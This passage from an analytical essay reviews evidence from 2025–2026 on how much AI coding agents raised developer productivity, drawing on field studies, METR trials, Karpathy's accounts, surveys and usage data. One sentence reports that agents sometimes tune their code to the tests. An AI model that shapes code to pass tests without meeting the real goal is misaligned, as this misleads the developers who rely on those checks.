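Field studies cover far more developers than a trial can, but the developers choose whether to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

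The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers produced 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Much of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

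One study found a gain of about 12% when a developer first used AI, and a doubling after about nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12%, which was not significantly different from zero. METR's trial had used only large, mature projects, the kind in which this study found the smaller gain.

With the extra output, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The rate at which developers reversed earlier changes didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss slow damage such as code that nobody understands. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as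 an upper bound on what others should expect.

### From commits to releases

A pull request is still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI through the stages of software production. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

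Agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, raised lines changed by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases (packaged versions for users) by 20%. Together with autocomplete and agents that work unattended, they raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. More new apps also appeared in three of four large app marketplaces, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

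The explanation that Demirer and colleagues propose is that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two inputs can't replace each other at all. In a model of this kind, even unlimited free code multiplies the output of the next stage by at most

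(1 − s)^(−1/3),

where s is the share of that stage's cost that the code used to account for. If s is one half, the limit is 1.26, a gain of 26%. The estimates could still be too high. Developers tend to adopt new tools when they are busy, and adopting Docker, which packages software and involves no AI, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable lasting increase in commits in open-source projects that adopted agents. Demirer and colleagues, who did find a rise, followed people rather than projects. People can spread extra work over more projects, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that this doesn't establish how much more usable software there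 was.

Two field studies give decent but not conclusive evidence that the change came around December 2025. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November. Developers gradually learning to use the tool would not produce a jump in those weeks. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written also rose fastest after that release. However, their method produced just as large a jump for a made-up release date in August 2025, so it couldn't separate the effect of new models from growing use.

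### What a sound trial can miss

METR's first trial was careful, and its result holds up as a measurement of early 2025. But it could mislead anyone who treated it as a warning about late 2025, partly because such studies take months to publish.

| Study | Period or models covered | Published | Distance from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months before |
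| METR, 18 jobs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months before |
| METR, follow-up trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | 2 months after |
| METR, maintainers' reviews | Models from mid-2024 to September 2025 | March 2026 | 3 months after |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to March 2026 | May 2026 | 5 months after |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | July 2026 | 7 months after |

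Only two of the six studies came out early enough to serve as a warning, and both tested models from February 2025 or earlier. The trial appeared in July, two months after Claude Opus 4 was released. On METR's original suite, the longest 50% time horizon grew about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

The trial's jobs were also too short to show the change in December, which concerned work that would take a person several hours. METR asked developers to submit jobs of two hours at most and to split up longer ones. The trial could not credit an agent with work done while its user was busy on something else, unless the developer happened to report the time that way.

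The setting was also unfavourable to agents. Someone with five years' experience of a project already knows where the faulty code is, so an agent that finds it saves little time. Becker and colleagues warned that their results were consistent with large gains in new projects or unfamiliar code. A later study by He and colleagues found a difference of that kind between newer and older projects.

In mid-2025, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were around 70% to 75%, but even apart from the benchmark's own faults, this did not mean that agents would do most of the bug fixing. METR's work helped to explain why. The patches lacked tests and documentation, and a person had to spend time finishing them. METR's trial also showed that developers can think AI tools are speeding them up when the tools are slowing them down, which no benchmark could have revealed.

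That correction was right about how useful the tools were in the spring of 2025, but readers wrongly took it as evidence of how fast they were improving, which a single measurement can't show. The paper didn't encourage this reading. It reported early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix by itself, and added that if progress continued, "we may soon see significant speedup in this setting".

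### What to expect in July 2025

A reader in July could have combined the trial with the trend METR published in March. Suppose developers hand an agent a whole two-hour job and do it by hand if the agent fails. On METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 33% chance of completing such a job, so redoing failed work would take an average of 80 minutes per job. A 19% slowdown brings the total to 143 minutes, which leaves 63 minutes for prompting, waiting and review. With that overhead, delegating breaks even when the agent succeeds 53% of the time, which requires a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes.

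A projection from Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches that horizon in late June 2025 on METR's fast trend and in late October on its slow trend. By the same calculation, AI in mid-December would cut the time for a two-hour job by 25% on the fast trend and 4% on the slow one. METR's follow-up later measured cuts of 18% and 4% in its two groups.

The agreement is partly luck, because developers in the trial mostly worked back and forth with the AI instead of delegating whole jobs, and the curve is based on how long tasks take newcomers. If the true slowdown was 39%, the top of the trial's interval, break-even moves to between November 2025 and July 2026.

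Even so, a reader in July should have concluded that AI would probably stop slowing experts down on their own code by about the end of the year, and would help sooner on newer or less familiar code. They should also have expected to spend much of the time saved on review, and distrusted anyone's estimate of their own speedup, including a favourable one made in December.

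## Developers' reports, surveys and product use

METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed, so their reports are poor evidence of time saved. The reports are better evidence of what developers delegate, because developers know roughly how much of their code they still type. The reference date of December 2025 is based largely on one such report, by Andrej Karpathy, who two months earlier had said of agents that "they just don't work".

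### Karpathy in October 2025

Karpathy made that remark in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He meant agents that could stand in for an employee or an intern. He thought existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them, and he expected those problems to take about a decade to solve. He also called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard the interview, and he attributed the disagreement to Karpathy's different definition of "agent".

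Karpathy was more specific in the interview about his own code. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines that build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish. The program trains its model on eight graphics processors, which have to combine their results during training. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the agents kept suggesting the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't need and called outdated functions. He could clean up their code, but he judged the agents "not net useful" on this project and preferred autocomplete.

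He did use models for two parts of it, a report generator and a faster version of the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. The report generator was routine code that nothing else depended on. The new tokenizer was in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, but he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. Both were easy to review, and by the break-even rule such jobs are the first worth delegating. A careful listener in October could have learned that models were already useful for common or easily checked code and failed on unusual code. His ten-year estimate was much less informative. Karpathy said it came from the intuition he had built up over 15 years in the field.

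### From 20% agents to 80%

In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he had gone from about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. He suspected that at least one engineer in ten was experiencing a similar change.

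He still had many complaints, including that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch them "like a hawk". He also said that agents mainly let him take on more projects, rather than finish the same ones faster.

A month later Karpathy made the stronger claim that agents had basically not worked before December. In the full passage, reproduced by Willison (2026), he said the change came "specifically this last December" instead of gradually, and added "a number of asterisks". His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in English. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered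 a finished result. He thought the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Finishing a weekend's work in half an hour closely fits the definition of the event. But he had already said that agents wrote common kinds of code well, and a dashboard is much closer to that than nanochat is, so his two accounts differ partly because the projects did. His figures for November and December are better evidence because they describe his ordinary work in consecutive months, but they are one person's rough estimates, and his mix of projects may also have changed.

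### Earlier converts and remaining doubters

Some programmers changed their minds sooner. The engineer who had tested Devin at Liquid AI was paying for it by April 2025, and Luu was a heavy user later that year, although both described serious failures. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes a feature that its writer, who had noticed a first jump that summer, later added in four days. The writer guesses that it would normally have taken two months, because it required learning a new method and a new software library, but admits that things don't always go so well.

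In late 2025, some programmers with long careers stopped writing code by hand. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who had written code by hand for almost four decades and realised only afterwards that he had stopped. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that it had written all of his code for more than two months, according to Addy Osmani's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. Osmani was writing in the week of Karpathy's January post, so Cherny switched in about November. Cherny works for the company that sells the tool and knows it better than almost any customer.

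Others use agents heavily but deny that agents have taken over the job. *An AI Odyssey* reports that agents sometimes miss the big picture, tune their code to the tests, and write code that doesn't fit the ideas behind the existing program. The work is research, and the writer learns what the code should do by writing it, so nobody could give an agent a full specification in advance. Osmani suspects that the switch to agents applies more to new or personal projects than to old ones. He and colleagues found the same pattern in their company's output.

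Allsopp (2026), in *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions*, gives a less charitable explanation for the doubters. He compares them to the scientists in Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions, who explained away one anomaly after another because their expertise depended on the old theory. Engineers could dismiss Copilot as "spicy autocomplete" and pasting code from ChatGPT as clunky, so they never had to revise their overall view. This probably describes some people well, but the argument applies equally to sceptics who were right, and METR's trial suggests that many were right in the spring of 2025.

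### Use rose while favourable opinion fell

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports 79%. But favourable opinion of the tools fell to 60% in 2025, from above 70% in both earlier years. Tech Brew (2025) reported that distrust of their accuracy rose from 31% to 46% in a year. The most common complaint in 2025, made by 66% of respondents, was that the tools gave answers that were almost right.

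The fall in favourable opinion may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 answers include the 16% of respondents who had no plans to use AI. If none of them had a favourable view, then 71% of the other respondents did, which is about the level of the earlier years. The drop therefore shows that users' opinion of AI had worsened only if the earlier surveys also asked people with no plans to use it. The same adjustment lowers distrust to 35%, still a little above the year before.

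Stack Overflow seems to have misread one of its own survey results. It reported that the share of professionals who thought AI struggled with complex tasks fell from 35% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. In the 2025 data, however, 29% is the share who rated the tools good or very good at such tasks, while 41% rated them bad or very poor. If the 35% for 2024 was also the share with a good opinion, opinion worsened.

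People can also use a tool more while liking it less, because they feel they have no choice. Marc Backes, a senior engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), now gives agents the work he used to enjoy. He fears being left behind, though his manager isn't pushing him to use them.

In June 2025, 14% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used agents at work every day. Among those who answered a question about the effects of agents, 70% agreed that agents had cut the time they spent on particular tasks, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code. Stack Overflow describes this group as agent users. However, it was about 3,000 people larger than the group who had said they used agents, so it may include people with little experience of them.

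Later surveys found much more use.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Use agents at least weekly | Use agents daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | May to June 2025 | 31,877 | 23% | 14% |
| Stack Overflow, short survey | April 2026 | 1,100 | 50% | 37% |
| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | over 15,000 | 90% | 68% |

The April 2026 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The figures from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, come from *"68% use them every day"* (2026) on the Japanese technology site ITmedia. The two 2026 surveys were at most three months apart but differ by almost a factor of two on daily use. JetBrains counted only professional developers, while Stack Overflow's 1,100 respondents included students and executives. The surveys disagree too much to give an exact growth rate, but use clearly rose a great deal after mid-2025.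 *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports a similar change among 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI wrote 28% of their code in 2025 and 56% in 2026.

In April 2026, 63% of survey respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In the annual survey that summer, nearly half were willing to trust AI when they could check its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to ITmedia's *Neither Python nor SQL* (2026). Karpathy had divided up his own work in much the same way in October.

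### Who answers, and when

Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also explains that the 2026 survey changed the question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. In that survey, 17.2% said they used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. This implies that about 83% used some, but the rise from 79% could easily come from the new wording.

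A bigger problem with using surveys as a warning is their age. People answered the 2025 survey between 29 May and 23 June, within weeks of Claude Code leaving preview, and some were presumably judging tools they had tried months before. Stack Overflow published the results at the end of July under the headline *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), and republished that article over the Christmas holidays, while programmers were trying the new models. In January 2026, Waters (2026) was still using the same answers, by then seven months old, to describe how developers worked. The change that Karpathy and the others described had happened since the survey.

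Developers' testimony has a related bias in the other direction, because people who post about their tools tend to enjoy trying them and adopt new models in the first week after release.

### Revenue and labelled code

Revenue is stronger evidence of a tool's usefulness than praise. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $500 million by early September 2025, roughly four months after the product left preview. AI Futures Project cited this figure when it graded its own scenario. It equals about $42 million a month, or some 420,000 customers if the average customer paid $100 a month.

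Revenue on this scale showed that many programmers, or their employers, thought agents were worth the money three months before the reference date. It couldn't show that the agents saved time, since users are poor judges of that, and it doesn't show what kind of work people delegated. Outsiders also can't check the figure, because only Anthropic has the accounts. Still, people should have asked what these customers were getting for their money, a question that hardly anyone reading benchmark scores would have asked. The survey respondents who underestimated AI revenue that year missed the same kind of growth.

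Public counts of agents' code arrived late. Public commits credited to AI tools rose to 16.46 million in September 2026, from about 830,000 a year earlier. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with some coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Counts of agents' code include only work that carries a tool's label. Allsopp mentions engineers who paid for their own subscriptions and sometimes hid their use of AI from their employers, so early counts were probably too low.

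### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn runs from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

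That growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that the figure would jump with each new model if it depended only on the models' ability. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more work on their own than people give them. Users' habits fit this account. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Part of this difference may exist because people who dislike the tool don't stay for 750 sessions.

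Smooth growth is weaker evidence of an overhang than it appears. The longest turns went from 25 minutes to 45 in about a hundred days, a doubling time of roughly four months, which is close to the pace at which METR's horizons were growing. If users' trust only kept up with the models, the curve would look the same, as long as users didn't all change their habits in the week of a release. Faster models also shorten turns, which could hide a jump. And Anthropic's user base doubled between January and mid-February, while the longest turns got shorter.

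Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. METR counts human working time, so if Claude Code works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn does about three and a half hours of human work, and most of the gap disappears for these rare turns. At that speed, the median turn would equal only about four minutes of human work, but many requests to a coding agent are small regardless of what the agent can do.

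Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These staff had long had access to the tool, so learning to use it explains less of the gain than it would among new users. But the figures come from the vendor, and they don't distinguish the effect of better models from that of improvements to Claude Code itself.

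### A sudden jump or an unused ability

Agents may have become much better in a few weeks at the end of 2025 or, according to the "coding overhang" argument, they could already do most of this work and people were slow to find out. Fowler quotes Willison's compromise, that models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". This is the threshold effect of the break-even rule, and Karpathy's figures allow a rough test of it.

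Suppose that each of his jobs becomes worth delegating once the 50% horizon passes some threshold length, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On METR's original suite, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.1 between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. For that growth to raise the delegated share from 20% to 80%, about two thirds of the thresholds would have to fall within a range whose top is only 2.4 times its bottom. A working programmer's jobs surely vary more than that. If two thirds of the thresholds were within a factor of three of the median, the share would have risen to only about 43%.

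A steady trend and a threshold can explain a good part of Karpathy's switch, but probably not all of it. The calculation assumes that in November he was still using a model no better than GPT-5. If he was using a better one, the trend and threshold explain less. The new models may have improved in ways that METR's tasks don't capture, such as staying coherent through a long job, which Karpathy emphasised. His habits and tools may also have changed. Osmani credits written specifications, reusable instructions and links to other software along with the models.

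The overhang argument is most convincing for ordinary programmers. Many of them could have saved time with agents by the summer of 2025, at least on new projects and code that was easy to check, and the surveys show that they adopted agents over the following year. Fowler's point about the Christmas break is also consistent with this.

Catching up with existing tools does not explain the change well for people who were already using agents heavily. Karpathy was using agents every day in October and still found them a net loss on nanochat. The earliest adopters of Claude Code had also had months to learn the tool, and their commits jumped after the release of Opus 4.5 in the data of Demirer and colleagues. Their behaviour is the best evidence that the models improved abruptly then, although the company data from He and colleagues were less clear. Heavy users probably responded to better models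 within weeks, while everyone else was probably responding partly to models that had been on sale since the summer.

### Lead time

| Evidence | Became public | Distance from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Devin's tester pays $500 a month | April 2025 | 8 months before |
| 14% of survey respondents use agents daily | July 2025 | 5 months before |
| Claude Code passes $500 million in annualised revenue | September 2025 | 3 months before |
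| Karpathy finds agents "not net useful" on nanochat | October 2025 | 2 months before |
| Karpathy reports 80% agents | January 2026 | 1 month after |
| Anthropic publishes the length of turns | February 2026 | 2 months after |
| 37% of survey respondents use agents daily | May 2026 | 5 months after |

Developers' accounts gave up to eight months' warning, but only to readers who knew which ones to believe. In April 2025, a reader could find both the Devin tester's cautious enthusiasm and Answer.AI's account, from three months earlier, of 14 failures in 20 tasks. Both were honest reports by skilled people. Karpathy's October statement, the best known of the year, misled anyone who stopped at "they just don't work", though his description of which jobs he delegated pointed in the right direction.

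Usage data was harder to misread but came later. By September, the survey and the revenue figure showed that a minority of programmers used agents daily, most people who answered the survey's question about time thought they saved some, and customers were paying on a large scale. A reader could have inferred from this, three months before the end of the year, that agents were already useful for some work. Neither source covered jobs of several hours, so the reader would still have needed METR's trend to expect agents to do those by the end of the year.
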